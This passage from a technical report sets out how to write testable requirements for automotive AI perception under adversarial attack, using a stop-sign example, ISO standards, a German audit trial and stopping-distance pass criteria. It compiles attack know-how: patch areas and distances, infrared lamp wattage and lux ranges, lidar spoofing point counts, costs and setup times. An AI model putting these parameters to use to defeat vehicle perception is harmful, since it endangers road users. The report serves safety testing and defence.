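*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) places the AI system and its trained models under ISO/PAS 8800, and the complete vehicle function and its non-AI elements under ISO 26262. In the running example, ISO/PAS 8800 covers the detector, and ISO 26262 covers the brake controller and the stop before the line. A requirement written only for the AI system would therefore omit the behaviour that matters to other road users.

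*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes the hardest step is already done, namely breaking down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper argues that no one has done this for Level 3 systems, which drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. If so, both the percentage P in the draft stop sign requirement and the detection rate the network needs to support it have to come from somewhere else.

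ISO is already replacing the specification. It marked the document for revision in February 2026, and in March it abandoned a proposal for a multi-part second edition at the same PAS level. On 7 October 2026 it registered two parts of a full International Standard, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety* (2026), as new projects. ISO plans to put definitions and concepts in Part 1 and general requirements in Part 2. The stated scope is unwanted vehicle behaviour "due to AI errors", again without mention of attacks. Both parts are at an early stage, so anyone writing a contract now will have to work with the 2024 text.

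A German-language article on the news site China.org.cn (September 2026) reports that Chinese and US experts will jointly lead work on an international standard for AI safety in vehicles. The article criticises current standards for offering only general principles. Li Bo of the Chinese automotive standards institute said the main aim is to set quantitative indicators, such as a failure rate of at most one incident per 10,000 operating hours, which developers would then divide among the AI subsystems.

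A limit on failures per hour suits random failures better than attacks. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 hours, and the car meets 20 stop signs an hour, or 200,000 in that time. If one sign in 100,000 carried an adversarial sticker, the car would meet about two of them, and running one would use up the allowance. If one sign in ten million did, the car could run every attacked sign it met and use only about 2% of the allowance on average. Nobody knows the true frequency, and it would rise if an attack became known to work. A requirement about attacked signs therefore needs its own pass rate, measured over approaches to those signs.

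### A German trial audit

The clearest example of turning a general requirement into a test comes from AIMobilityAuditPrep, a project BSI ran with the automotive supplier ZF and the testing company TÜV Informationstechnik. According to BSI's summary of the final results, *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022), the project was needed because suitable standards, methods and requirements for the risks of AI in vehicles were missing. The fullest account is *Towards Audit Requirements for AI-Based Systems in Mobility Applications*, by Alagarswamy, Berghoff and colleagues, who had found no AI-specific guidelines in the existing safety or security standards for road vehicles.

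They took the material relevant to AI from those standards and reworded it into 50 requirements on performance, robustness, explainability, external monitoring and documentation. Some apply to the entire system and others only to the AI subsystem.

Alagarswamy and colleagues graded every requirement by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), the risk scale in ISO 26262. The scale runs from A, the lowest risk, to D, the highest, and reflects how often people are exposed to a hazard, how well they can control it and how severe the injuries could be. The catalogue lists how strongly each requirement is recommended at each level, so an auditor can pick the ones that match the risk of a particular function. The grades do not always narrow the choice, because all three requirements that they present in detail are "highly recommended" at every level.

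For the trial, they compared ten functions, including lane keeping and collision avoidance. They chose a traffic-sign assistant, which shows the driver the current signs, because it was simple and cheap to test. They rated its relevance to safety as low, but reasoned that it might count as ASIL A if an automated driving system used the signs to regulate speed. They tested a single neural network trained on a public set of German signs in 43 classes. It received images already cropped to the sign, so the trial did not cover detection, tracking or braking.

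Requirement 7 reads: "The performance shall be compliant to the allowed worst-case error." This can't be tested as written, and Alagarswamy and colleagues recognized this, rating it as needing major work to make it concrete for each use. In their audit procedure, the auditor chooses and justifies the parameters, describes the test, and gives a verdict of pass or fail.

For Requirement 7, they measured performance by accuracy, took heavy rain as the worst case and set a pass mark of more than 90%. They argued that heavy rain is common in Germany and that 90% would be reliable enough for an assistance function, but stressed that a real audit would need experts to justify both choices. When they added simulated rain to 2,580 sign images, the network classified about 79% correctly and so failed the requirement. The sampling error with that many images is less than two percentage points, which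 is too small to explain the shortfall.

They repeated the audit using a PGD attack with a perturbation budget of 0.3 as the worst case. Accuracy fell to about 21%, so the network failed again. They added that physical attacks are a larger threat in reality and more important to test against.

Both verdicts were the same, but a network trained on rainy images might have passed the first test and failed the second. Two auditors could then have applied Requirement 7 correctly and reached opposite verdicts, like the two testers with the stop sign. The requirement becomes verifiable only when someone specifies the worst case in advance.

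The attack test also shows how much detail a specification needs. The paper gives a budget of 0.3 but no norm. If 0.3 is the largest change allowed to any pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which seems likely, it is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 and would allow the harmless shadow from the previous section but still not the sticker. If it were an L2 budget, spreading it evenly over the 60 by 60 crop would change each value by less than one brightness step. The paper also omits the number of attack steps and random starts, so another laboratory could not repeat the test exactly.

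The pass mark is also a problem because it averages over all the signs. If the 2,580 images were spread evenly over the 43 classes, there were 60 of each. A network could then get every image in four classes wrong, including stop signs, and still score 90.7% if it made no other mistakes. Ensuring that a network recognises stop signs requires a separate pass mark for them.

The same network, whose accuracy dropped to 21% under attack, passed the other two requirements. Requirement 30 is that the training, test and evaluation data be independent. The auditors checked this by reading the documentation and code and looking at the datasets. Requirement 33 is that the developer explain the network's decisions. For this, the auditors used a method that highlights the parts of an image that most influence the result, and looked at 60 images per class. They passed the network because the highlights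 were mostly on the centre of the image, where the sign is. Good documentation and plausible explanations are useful, but evidently they cannot replace an attack test.

Alagarswamy and colleagues planned to test all 50 requirements, move from simulation to real hardware and test facilities, and audit more complete systems, eventually including industrial ones. They also hoped to turn the work into a formal technical guideline. The news site B2B Cyber Security reported on a follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, which was to develop concrete test criteria and recommendations for automated driving. Published results from that project are hard to find, so the sign classifier remains the main worked example.

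### How far each document goes

The table compares the documents with the parts of a verifiable requirement: attacker, operating conditions, behaviour, measure and threshold, test method and software version.

| Document | What it fills in | What it leaves to the user |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 24029-1 (2021) | A survey of test methods | All the other parts |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) | A format for operating conditions (attributes with limits) and for behaviour (four properties); proof as a test method | The attacker; all numbers; what an inconclusive proof counts as |
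| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft, 2025) | Three measures with thresholds; the duty to fix and justify the thresholds beforehand; paired test data; a check when deployment changes the network's arithmetic | The attacker, apart from a "maximum perturbation"; threshold values; search effort |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | A process for deriving requirements on the AI system; an assurance argument that holds the evidence together | The attacker; the acceptable risk for the vehicle and its breakdown into error rates; pass marks |
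| AIMobilityAuditPrep (2022) | 50 requirements graded by ASIL; a three-step audit; a worked example with a 90% pass mark | The worst case and pass mark for each function; limits on physical attacks; search effort |

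## Describing the attacker in measurable terms

The standards and the German catalogue all leave the user to define the attacker. Security researchers have long had terms for this. Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2018), classify attackers as insiders or outsiders, malicious or rational, local or extended, active or passive, and direct or indirect. Someone who alters a road sign to fool a car's sensors is a malicious outsider who acts locally, actively and indirectly. These labels help engineers list possible attackers, but an attacker who uses a small sticker gets the same labels as one who uses a black sheet, so a tester could not work from them.

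Testers need threat parameters, which are measurable limits on what the attacker can do.

| Attack | Parameters and units |
|---|---|
| Printed pattern | Total area (m² or share of the sign); number of pieces; position; colours and material |
| Projected light | Intensity at the sign (W/m²); wavelength (nm); beam width (m); ambient light (lux); time switched on (s) |
| False lidar returns | Points per scan; distance (m), width (degrees) and speed (m/s) of the false object; start and duration (s) |
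| All three | Physical access; knowledge of the system; preparation time (hours); time on site (minutes); money |

A limit on an attacker's light should apply to the light that reaches the sign. The lamp's wattage is not enough to determine this, because a spreading beam is about a quarter as intense at 4 m as at 2 m. Lux suits ambient light but not an infrared lamp, because it is weighted by the sensitivity of the human eye, which barely detects infrared.

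For lidar, it is safer for a requirement to limit the false points an attacker can create than the equipment they can use. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes false points made with mirrors and no laser. As the mirrors grew from 0.18 to 0.6 m², a sparse scatter of points became a dense cluster that looked much more like a solid object. A requirement that limited only the attacker's laser power would not cover this attack.

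The motion of the false object can matter too, so testing only a stationary object can miss the largest error. In simulations for *D-SLAMSpoof* (2026), a false wall moved back and forth to confuse software that works out a vehicle's position from lidar data. When the software matched points up to 1 m apart, the error was largest with the wall moving at 9.8 m/s. At ten scans per second, the wall moved 0.98 m per scan, just within the matching distance.

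### Size, distance and resolution

The effect of a sticker depends on how many pixels it fills. The formula is the same as for the sign: focal length × size / distance. In the running example, the sign and a sticker 0.15 m wide appear as follows:

| Distance | Width of sign | Width of sticker | Sign surface per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 15 pixels | 3 pixels | 50 mm |
| 50 m | 30 pixels | 6 pixels | 25 mm |
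| 25 m | 60 pixels | 12 pixels | 12.5 mm |
| 12 m | 125 pixels | 25 pixels | 6 mm |

At 50 m, the sticker fills 36 pixels, and any detail much finer than 25 mm blurs away. At 25 m, it fills 144 pixels. A sharper camera therefore makes the sign easier to detect but also captures more detail in the attacker's pattern.

Wu and colleagues, who developed the defence AdROD, measured how a patch's effect varies with distance. On a private road, they attached a printed patch to a stop sign and drove a camera towards it from 20 m. Against an undefended detector, the patch had no effect between 20 and 12 m. It then succeeded in 78% of frames between 12 and 8 m and in all of them between 8 and 4 m, but in only 46% over the last few metres. They explain that the camera could not capture enough of the pattern at long range, and that the patch's design had rarely allowed for extreme close-ups.

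Those distances apply only to that camera. With it, the patch began to work at 12 m, and a car at 30 mph needs roughly 15 m to brake, so the car would have seen the sign in time. If the camera's focal length was 1,000 pixels, the sign was 62.5 pixels wide at 12 m. The running example's camera shows the sign at that width from 24 m, so if pixel width is what matters, the same patch would start working well before the braking point.

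A wide lens has the opposite effect. In a second test by Wu and colleagues, the camera had a horizontal field of view of 74.5°. If the network receives images 640 pixels wide, the focal length is 320 / tan(37.25°), or about 420 pixels. The sign is then 30 pixels wide at 10.5 m, rather than at 50 m as in the running example. The requirement must therefore state both the range of distances and the focal length. It should give the focal length at the resolution the network receives, because many systems shrink the image before passing it to the network.

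The formula also shows that some physical tests reveal little about driving. *The Outline of Deception* (2025) used A4 prints as test signs and photographed some of them from 0.5 m. At that distance, a print 0.21 m wide looks as large as a full-size stop sign does at 1.8 m, and a car that close to the sign has usually passed the stop line.

*AdvScene* reports that larger patches generally work better, but that every size tested lost effect outside a favourable range of distances and angles. A car sees a roadside sign from one side only, along its lane, so a tester should film from the lane and not average over viewpoints all around the sign.

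### Recent measurements

Several recent studies give enough detail to help set limits. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues covered a full-size car with a printed pattern (*Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, 2026). Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues shone patterned infrared light on traffic signs (*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, 2025). Sato, Suzuki and colleagues aimed lasers at the lidar of a moving car (*On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, 2025).

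| Study | Equipment | Conditions | Sensor | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Printed patch on a stop sign | 20 km/h | Wide-angle camera, 10 frames per second | 72–76% |
| Lyu and colleagues | Printed camouflage on a car | 150 samples at varied distances and angles | Several cameras combined | 51% on average |
| Zimmer and colleagues | 12 W infrared lamp, 2 m from the sign | 10 and 30 km/h, from 30 m; about 1,000 lux | Camera without an infrared filter | 80–99% of frames |
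| Sato and colleagues, hiding a pedestrian | Roadside laser | Up to 60 km/h, from up to 110 m | Newer lidar with randomised timing | At least 96% until the car is 20 m away |
| Sato and colleagues, adding a wall | Roadside laser | 60 km/h | Older lidar with a predictable scan | About 250 points at 50–60 m, 1,000 at 20–30 m |

The percentages are not comparable because they measure different things. Lyu and colleagues count only cars that the system detected when they had their normal paint, which gives their figure a baseline. Their 51% is for networks whose internal parameters they had not used to design the pattern.

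Colour also affects how well a print works. In simulation, Wu and colleagues shifted the lightness of their patch towards that of its surroundings. At 40 km/h, a car with the undefended detector still missed more than half of its stops when the shift was 60% complete, and more than 10% when the lightness matched fully. A limit on contrast would therefore weaken this attack but not stop it. The effect of some materials also depends on the lighting. Gupta and Passerone describe reflective patches that have no effect by day but work in a car's headlights, so a daytime test would miss them.

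The infrared attack depends heavily on ambient light. Zimmer and colleagues found that a 5 W lamp worked up to about 300 lux, and they used a 12 W lamp up to about 1,100 lux. In their simulations with German signs, the share of stop signs classified as speed limits fell from 76% at 10 lux to 69% at 2,000 lux and 15% at 4,000 lux. Daylight is often much brighter and can reach about 18,000 lux even without direct sun. At that level, an attacker would need roughly 200 to 300 W if the power needed rises in proportion to ambient light. The attack is therefore most plausible at dusk, at night or in deep shade. Headlights would hardly weaken it, since European rules limit them to about 22 lux on a sign 2 m high and 9 m away.

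The camera matters just as much. Zimmer and colleagues assumed that it has no infrared filter. They report that modern cars commonly lack one because filters cost money and impair vision in low light. A supplier whose camera has a filter could reasonably ask for a different limit, but should have to show that the filter blocks the wavelength in question.

For lidar, Sato and colleagues show that the number of false points depends on distance. It peaked at about 1,000 per scan when a false wall was 20 to 30 m away, and fell to about 400 within 10 m. A single figure for all distances would therefore be too strict at some and too lenient at others. Based on earlier experiments, *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for lidar attacks, assumes that a roadside attacker can add thousands of points per frame.

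To hide a pedestrian from lidar, the attacker has to keep the laser on target over many scans, but Sato and colleagues warn that a false wall may cause hard braking even if it appears in only a few. In their low-speed tests, a development vehicle running open-source driving software hit an inflatable car that the laser had hidden and stopped for a wall that did not exist.

### Knowledge, access, time and money

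It is better for a test plan to list what the tester receives than to use the terms "white-box" and "black-box", which are too coarse. AdROD keeps generating new variants of its detector as the car drives. Wu and colleagues tested it against attackers with increasing knowledge of the system. An attacker with only the original detector succeeded on 19.5% of test images, and one who also had the variant generator succeeded on 25.7%. No attacker had the random numbers that the car draws while driving.

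But when Wu and colleagues designed the patch against ten detector variants instead of two, with the same knowledge, the attack's success rate fell to 15.3%. They think a single patch is harder to find when it has to fool more detectors. "Full knowledge" alone could therefore describe either attack, so the tester should also record how they searched for the patch.

An attacker targeting lidar may need to know the sensor but not the network. The attack that hid the pedestrian did not require a predictable scan pattern, but the false wall did, and newer lidars avoid such patterns by randomising their timing. Suppliers can't count on keeping the sensor model secret. *SLAMSpoof* (2025) points out that an attacker can identify a lidar from its appearance or from documents, and can learn the route of a vehicle such as an automated bus in advance.

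What the attacker can physically access determines which cars are at risk. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026) distinguishes attacks on the scene, attacks that inject light into the camera, and attacks on the camera itself. A sticker on a sign can affect every car that passes, whereas a scratched lens affects one car wherever it goes. A sign inspector could find the sticker but not the scratch. The infrared display in *The Spectrum Strikes Back* is harder for an inspector to find than a sticker, because the attacker can switch it on when a car arrives.

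An attacker needs time to design an attack and time to set it up. Lyu and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one graphics processor to design their camouflage. Zimmer and colleagues needed about four minutes to compute a light pattern and 50 seconds to set it up, and they put their equipment cost below $50. The laser system cost about $2,300, plus over $11,000 for laboratory instruments. Sato and colleagues think cheaper parts could replace most of those instruments. IT security evaluators combine such figures into a score, but a tester can use them directly as limits on the attacker's time and budget.

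### Choosing the limits

Demonstrated attacks are a good starting point, because a supplier can hardly call an attack unrealistic if someone has already fooled similar networks with paper and a printer. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a test in which two printed bars covered about 19% of a real speed-limit sign. Four undefended networks, each tested at four distances, classified the sign correctly in only 6 of 16 cases. All the photographs were taken within 4.6 m, so the test supports a limit on the area covered but provides little evidence about range.

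Some demonstrations don't provide the measurements needed to set a limit. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes high success rates in the physical world, but shows the results as pictures without a distance, a printed size or a success rate.

A limit copied from the last published attack can go out of date quickly. According to Sato and colleagues' survey, earlier laser attacks had only reached vehicles moving at up to 5 km/h, from up to 15 m away. A carmaker that had copied those figures as limits would have excluded the 60 km/h attack just before someone demonstrated it.

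A calculation from physical limits would have been a better guide. An aiming error of 1° moves a beam by about 1.7 m at 100 m, which would miss the lidar. But Sato and colleagues used an off-the-shelf motor with steps of about 0.09°, which move the beam 15 cm at that distance, and their beam was about 60 cm wide. Better equipment therefore made long-range aiming possible, and a carmaker could have allowed for that before anyone built the system.

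The attacker may also want to avoid attention. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, designed patterns that a network classifies as a traffic sign but that people see as a logo or graffiti. They tested how people see such patterns in a user study, where 68% of participants recognised patterns from an earlier method as real signs. A carmaker could show people photographs of altered stop signs and ask whether they would report the signs. Their answers may justify a limit on stickers, but not on infrared light, which nobody would see.

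If the limits on the attacker are too narrow, they favour defences built around them. One defence that Wu and colleagues tested, designed mainly for square patches, reduced the success rate of a square patch on people from 59% to 12%, but that of a rectangular patch only from 69% to 64%. A requirement limited to square patches would therefore overstate how well this defence works.

An area limit for each attacker can also miss attacks by several people working together. In simulations for *Dynamic Deception* (2026), a pattern on a pedestrian's shirt made a car stop only when the pattern was about as large as a stop sign, so the attack splits the pattern between two pedestrians whose shirts line up from the camera's viewpoint. The limit should apply to the pattern's total area, however many pieces or people are involved.

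Limits that are too wide also make the test useless, because if every product fails, the customer can't tell a good one from a bad one and the supplier can fairly object. When Wu and colleagues laid semi-transparent patterns over the whole sign, every detector performed worse once the opacity rose above 30%.

### The attacker in the stop-sign requirement

An octagonal sign 0.75 m wide has a face area of about 0.47 m². The table's figures for attacker profile A are provisional, and the carmaker should mark them "to be resolved" until someone has checked them.

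| Parameter | Provisional limit | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 25% of the face in total, or about 0.12 m² (five stickers 0.15 m square) | Leaves some margin above the 19% already demonstrated |
| Shape and position | Up to five pieces of any shape, anywhere on the front | Avoids rewarding a defence against one shape |
| Appearance | Most people shown the sign still read it as a stop sign and would not report it | Excludes changes that would soon lead to a repair |
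| Material | Matt prints in any ordinary ink colour; nothing reflective, fluorescent or luminous | Reflective material needs its own night test |
| Exposure | In place for the whole approach, from 83 m to the stop line | A sticker stays on the sign; at 83 m the sign is 18 pixels wide |
| Knowledge | Full copy of the network and its defences, but not random numbers drawn while driving | The result should not depend on secrecy |
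| Access | The front of the sign only | Attacks on the car need a separate requirement |
| Preparation | 100 hours on one graphics processor; ten working days | Five times the computing time that Lyu and colleagues needed |
| Time at the sign | Five minutes | Enough to attach prints, but not to rebuild the sign |
| Money | $1,000 excluding wages | Allows for prints and rented computing |

The 18-pixel figure comes from Zimmer and colleagues, who found it was the smallest sign size their network could classify. The carmaker should replace it with the figure for its own detector.

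Testers should also try smaller areas, such as 5% and 15%. If the car stops reliably at 15% but almost never at 25%, the customer will want to know how confident the carmaker is in the limit. The black sheet is now clearly outside the profile. A tester who uses only an old sticker design has not used the knowledge and preparation time the profile allows.

The carmaker should also record why the profile leaves out lasers and lamps. Leaving out lasers is easy to justify if the car recognises stop signs by camera alone, because false lidar points don't change the camera image. The infrared lamp is harder to exclude, since it is cheap and the attacker doesn't have to touch the sign. It probably needs its own requirement, with a limit on the lamp's intensity at the sign and tests at dusk and at night.

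## Setting the pass criterion from stopping distance

With the attacker defined, the stop-sign requirement still needs a pass criterion. Suppliers often report accuracy per image, the share of test images in which the network recognises the sign. This is a poor criterion because it doesn't show when the errors happen. The car in the running example takes about 224 pictures of the sign over the last 100 m. Suppose three detectors each recognise the sign in 70% of those pictures. Detector A misses it only beyond 70 m, so the car has plenty of time to stop. Detector B recognises it in every picture on seven approaches out of ten and in none on the other three, so the car runs three signs in ten. Detector C misses it between 40 and 10 m on every approach, when the car should be braking.

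The usual scores for object detection have the same weakness. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that missing a parked car 50 m away in the next lane lowers the score as much as missing a vehicle 10 m ahead on a collision course. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) adds that these scores may hardly penalise a detector that misplaces the near side of an obstacle, which is the side the car would hit.

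### How far the car needs to stop

Vassilev and colleagues base their criterion on the car's stopping distance in metres:

> stopping distance = s × r / 3.6 + s² / (250 × f)

Here s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction between tyres and road. The first term is the distance the car covers before it brakes, and the second is the braking distance. At 48.29 km/h with a reaction time of 1 second, the car travels about 13.4 m before braking. On dry asphalt (f = 0.75) it then needs about 12.4 m to brake, for a total of 25.84 m. On wet asphalt (f = 0.25) the braking distance triples and the total is 50.72 m.

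Both inputs have a large effect on the result:

| Reaction time | Friction | Stopping distance | Width of sign in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 0.75 | 16.5 m | 91 pixels |
| 1 s | 0.75 | 25.84 m | 58 pixels |
| 1 s | 0.25 | 50.72 m | 30 pixels |
| 1 s | 0.1 | 106.7 m | 14 pixels |
| 8 s | 0.75 | 119.7 m | 13 pixels |

One second is a typical reaction time for a human driver. Kaul and colleagues assume 0.3 seconds from sensor to brakes in an automated car. Vassilev and colleagues cite averages of 0.82 to 0.93 seconds for automated vehicles, but up to 8 seconds when the system disengages. A supplier could therefore make the test much easier by claiming a short reaction time. The requirement should define reaction time as the whole delay between the camera and the brakes, including any frames the tracker needs to confirm a sign.

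"Wet road" is also too vague, since the study's friction range for wet or icy asphalt (0.1 to 0.6) gives stopping distances from 29 to 107 m. Dry tracks differ too. *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), specifies a test surface with a peak friction of 1.02, for which the formula gives 22.6 m.

The dry-road figure implies braking at about 7.2 m/s², although Vassilev and colleagues describe the result as a comfortable stop. Kaul and colleagues class braking up to 2 m/s² as comfortable and over 6 m/s² as an emergency. At 2 m/s², the car would need 58 m to stop, including the one-second reaction. The 25.84 m is therefore the minimum stopping distance, and a carmaker that wants smooth stops needs a longer one.

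A car can also meet the criterion by driving more slowly. If its detector recognises the sign only from 25.84 m, it can still stop in time on the wet road from about 32 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, a group working on the UN rules for automated lane keeping discussed how a car should adapt its speed when its braking or detection range is impaired.

### Recognised in time, and still recognised

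Vassilev and colleagues count perception as passing if its confidence in the stop sign reaches 0.75 before the car is within the stopping distance, and then stays at or above that level as the car gets closer. They added the second condition because a sudden loss of confidence might make the car release its brakes.

One of Vassilev and colleagues' two runs with a real vehicle met one condition but failed another. A person stood partly in front of the sign while a human drove towards it at about 10 mph. Confidence rose above 0.75 at about 28 m, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 m, and recovered by about 7 m. The car needed only 6 m to stop, so it had recognised the sign in time, but the run failed because recognition had not lasted. Vassilev and colleagues call this unsafe. However, the car would cover the 3 m gap in recognition in about 0.7 seconds at 10 mph, or 1.3 seconds at 5 mph, the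 speed to which the driver slowed. A planner that keeps a detected sign in memory for two seconds might therefore have handled the gap.

The second condition is very strict if it applies to every frame. At constant speed, the running example's camera takes about 35 frames between 25.84 and 10 m. If the detector had an independent 99% chance of recognising the sign in each frame, it would recognise it in all 35 only about 70% of the time. On the wet road, with 91 frames, the figure is 40%. A requirement should therefore state the longest gap in recognition it allows. Attacks tend to cause consecutive misses, so Shen and colleagues report an attack's best success rate over a run of consecutive frames as well as its average.

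The requirement must also specify the distance at which the condition ends, because the sign leaves the image as the car approaches. If the image is 1,920 pixels wide and the sign stands 3 m to one side of the camera, this happens at about 6 m.

### What the NIST study found

Vassilev and colleagues tested five detectors trained on the same general photo dataset: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two sizes of DETR. For each image, they set any confidence below 0.20 to zero and averaged the five values.

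The first set of 972 scenarios used three levels of each weather and sun setting. A second set of 1,056 had harsher weather and more kinds of obstruction. Across both sets, these included:

- an ambulance parked in two positions, and a fire engine behind the sign
- a tree, a pole, a pedestrian and two kinds of bush
- black graffiti, an adversarial patch, and a low-resolution copy of the patch
- a different, low-resolution model of the stop sign

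The researchers describe a "significant portion" of the scenarios as robust, but give no overall pass rate. They chose the failures below to illustrate particular problems, so the table can't be used to estimate how common failures are.

| Scene | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Distance at which it finally reached 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, ambulance partly hiding the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
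| Night and rain, same ambulance | About 0 | 12.55 m |
| Rain, fog and low sun, tree | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Clear, altered sign | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Fog and low sun, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

The stopping distance here is 25.55 m, slightly less than the formula gives. A car with a 1-second reaction time that waited for a confidence of 0.75 would reach the sign at almost full speed in all five scenes, because it travels 13.4 m before braking.

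The case most relevant to an attack is the sign with altered contrast, texture and colour in clear weather. Average confidence was about 0.65 from 43.55 to 34.55 m, then fell to about 0.15 at 31.55 m, even though the sign appeared larger in the image. Wu and colleagues' printed patch had no effect until the camera was close enough to capture its pattern, and something similar may have happened here. A test that stopped at 35 m would have missed the drop.

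### Limits of the study as a model

A supplier should not copy the averaged confidence. The average is a proxy for a single detector's uncertainty, and a real car may well run only one of the five. If four detectors gave a confidence of 0.95 and the fifth detected nothing, the average would be 0.76, and a car that used only the fifth would pass despite missing the sign. Agreement between detectors doesn't guarantee a correct result either. In the other real run, at 25 mph, all five missed the sign at the stopping distance.

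Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that the threshold of 0.75 is also a choice. They wanted to limit false alarms, and similar studies use 0.70 to 0.80. But confidence scores from different networks are not comparable, and the scene with the tree would have passed at the stopping distance if the threshold had been 0.70. A better threshold for a particular car is the confidence at which its planner begins to brake.

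Vassilev and colleagues judged every simulated scenario by the dry stopping distance, even those with heavy rain and puddles. A detector that first recognised the sign at 30 m in the rain would pass, although the car would need 50.72 m to stop on the wet road. The simulator also simplifies weather and leaves out motion blur. They tested only stop signs, and their two real-world runs had a person in front of the sign and no attack.

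The study's biggest limitation for an adversarial requirement is that its graffiti and patches were fixed designs from earlier work, not optimised against these five detectors. The criterion can be used with a stronger attack, but passing the study's own scenarios would be little evidence that a detector can withstand the attacker in profile A, who has a full copy of the network and 100 hours of computing.

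### When the attack invents an object

An attacker can also make perception detect something that isn't there, such as a false wall or a fake stop sign. The harm is then needless braking, which could cause a rear-end collision. Ma and colleagues measured the success of their fake signs by the share of trials in which the vehicle stopped. This measure is easy to verify, but it would not count a car that brakes hard and then drives on.

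Kaul and colleagues calculate how hard an invented object would make the car brake. For a stationary object, their formula is

> braking = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the car's speed in m/s, R the distance to the object and t the reaction time. With their reaction time of 0.3 seconds, a false wall 25 m ahead of the car in the running example demands 4.3 m/s², and one 50 m ahead demands only 2.0 m/s².

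They then estimate the speed lost by multiplying the average braking demand by the time the object persists. One detector reported a non-existent object for 19 seconds while the car was moving at about 8 m/s. The braking demand never exceeded 1.6 m/s², but the estimated speed loss was 7.2 m/s, well into their most severe category, which starts at 5 m/s. This measure picks up long, mild disturbances that a limit on peak braking would miss. It is not a real loss of speed, because the recorded car did not react to the false object. The worst case scored 200 m/s, which is physically impossible for a car to lose. They recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, not for certification.

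Measuring the car's actual braking gives a better pass criterion. Under the eCFR standard, a false activation of emergency braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to the driver's own braking. The standard's two tests, run at 80 km/h, use a steel plate on the road and a gap between two parked cars. Neither test involves an attack, but a tester could apply the same limit to a false wall. By Kaul and colleagues' formula, the car in the running example would exceed the limit if it braked to avoid a false wall less than about 41 m away.

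The limit may change before it takes effect. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA, the US road safety agency, announced a proposal to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). It also asked for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking.

Testers need to test for both hidden and invented objects with the same software and settings, because a supplier can usually reduce one error by accepting more of the other. In Kaul and colleagues' results for cars on one dataset, a system combining camera and lidar reported 3,440 non-existent objects and missed 3,865 real ones. A lidar-only system missed fewer real objects (3,252) but reported 36,239 non-existent ones.

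The stopping-distance criterion also applies to hidden obstacles. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) treats an object as critical when it is closer than the distance the car needs to keep from it. For a pedestrian or another vehicle, eCFR uses the simplest pass criterion: the car must not touch it.

### When the attack moves the lane

For lane keeping, the equivalent of stopping distance is the space between the car and the lane line. For its braking tests, eCFR allows lane lines to be 2.7 m to 4.5 m apart. A car 1.8 m wide in the centre of the lane has 0.45 m on each side at the narrowest spacing and 1.35 m at the widest. The same standard allows the test car to move up to 0.3 m from its intended path, which would leave only 0.15 m on one side in the narrowest lane. The tester should therefore record the car's position on unaltered markings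 before testing altered ones.

At a sideways acceleration of 1 m/s², which Kaul and colleagues class as comfortable, the car crosses this 0.45 m in about 0.95 seconds, so a driver who takes a second to react would be too late. A suitable criterion is that no wheel touches the line at any point in the run. An average position error would hide a brief departure, just as per-image accuracy hides a late detection.

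### The measure and threshold for the stop sign

The main measure remains the share of approaches in which the car stops before the line. The recognition distance is a supporting criterion for perception, and how the two fit together depends on how the carmaker divides the duty between the network and the rest of the vehicle. The supporting criterion could read:

> At 48.29 km/h, perception shall report the altered stop sign from the stopping distance until the car is 10 m from the stop line, with no gap longer than 0.1 seconds.

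The tester should measure both distances from the front bumper to the line. The camera is farther from the sign than the bumper is from the line. If the camera sits 2 m behind the bumper and the line is 1 m before the sign, the difference is 3 m, and the sign is 52 pixels wide at the dry stopping distance instead of 58.

| Entry | Provisional value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance | 25.84 m at friction 0.75; 50.72 m at friction 0.25 | Reaction time of 1 second; the tester recalculates it for the friction of the actual track |
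| Confidence | The level at which the car's planner begins to brake | The supplier declares it before the test |
| Longest gap | 3 frames (0.1 s) | The car travels 1.3 m in this time |
| Share of correct stops (P) | 95% | To be resolved |
| Number of approaches | 59 on each surface, all with a correct stop | A car that stopped only 95% of the time would manage this in fewer than 5% of such series |
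| Baseline | The same number of approaches to the clean sign | Shows whether a failure is due to the sticker |
| False braking | Less than 0.25 g on the same road without a stop sign | Prevents a pass by braking everywhere |

All 59 approaches use the same sticker design, which should be the most effective one the tester has found. The 95% figure reflects what a test of this length can support, not an acceptable accident rate, so the carmaker still has to justify letting the car fail to stop at up to one altered sign in twenty.

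## Using a competent human driver as the reference

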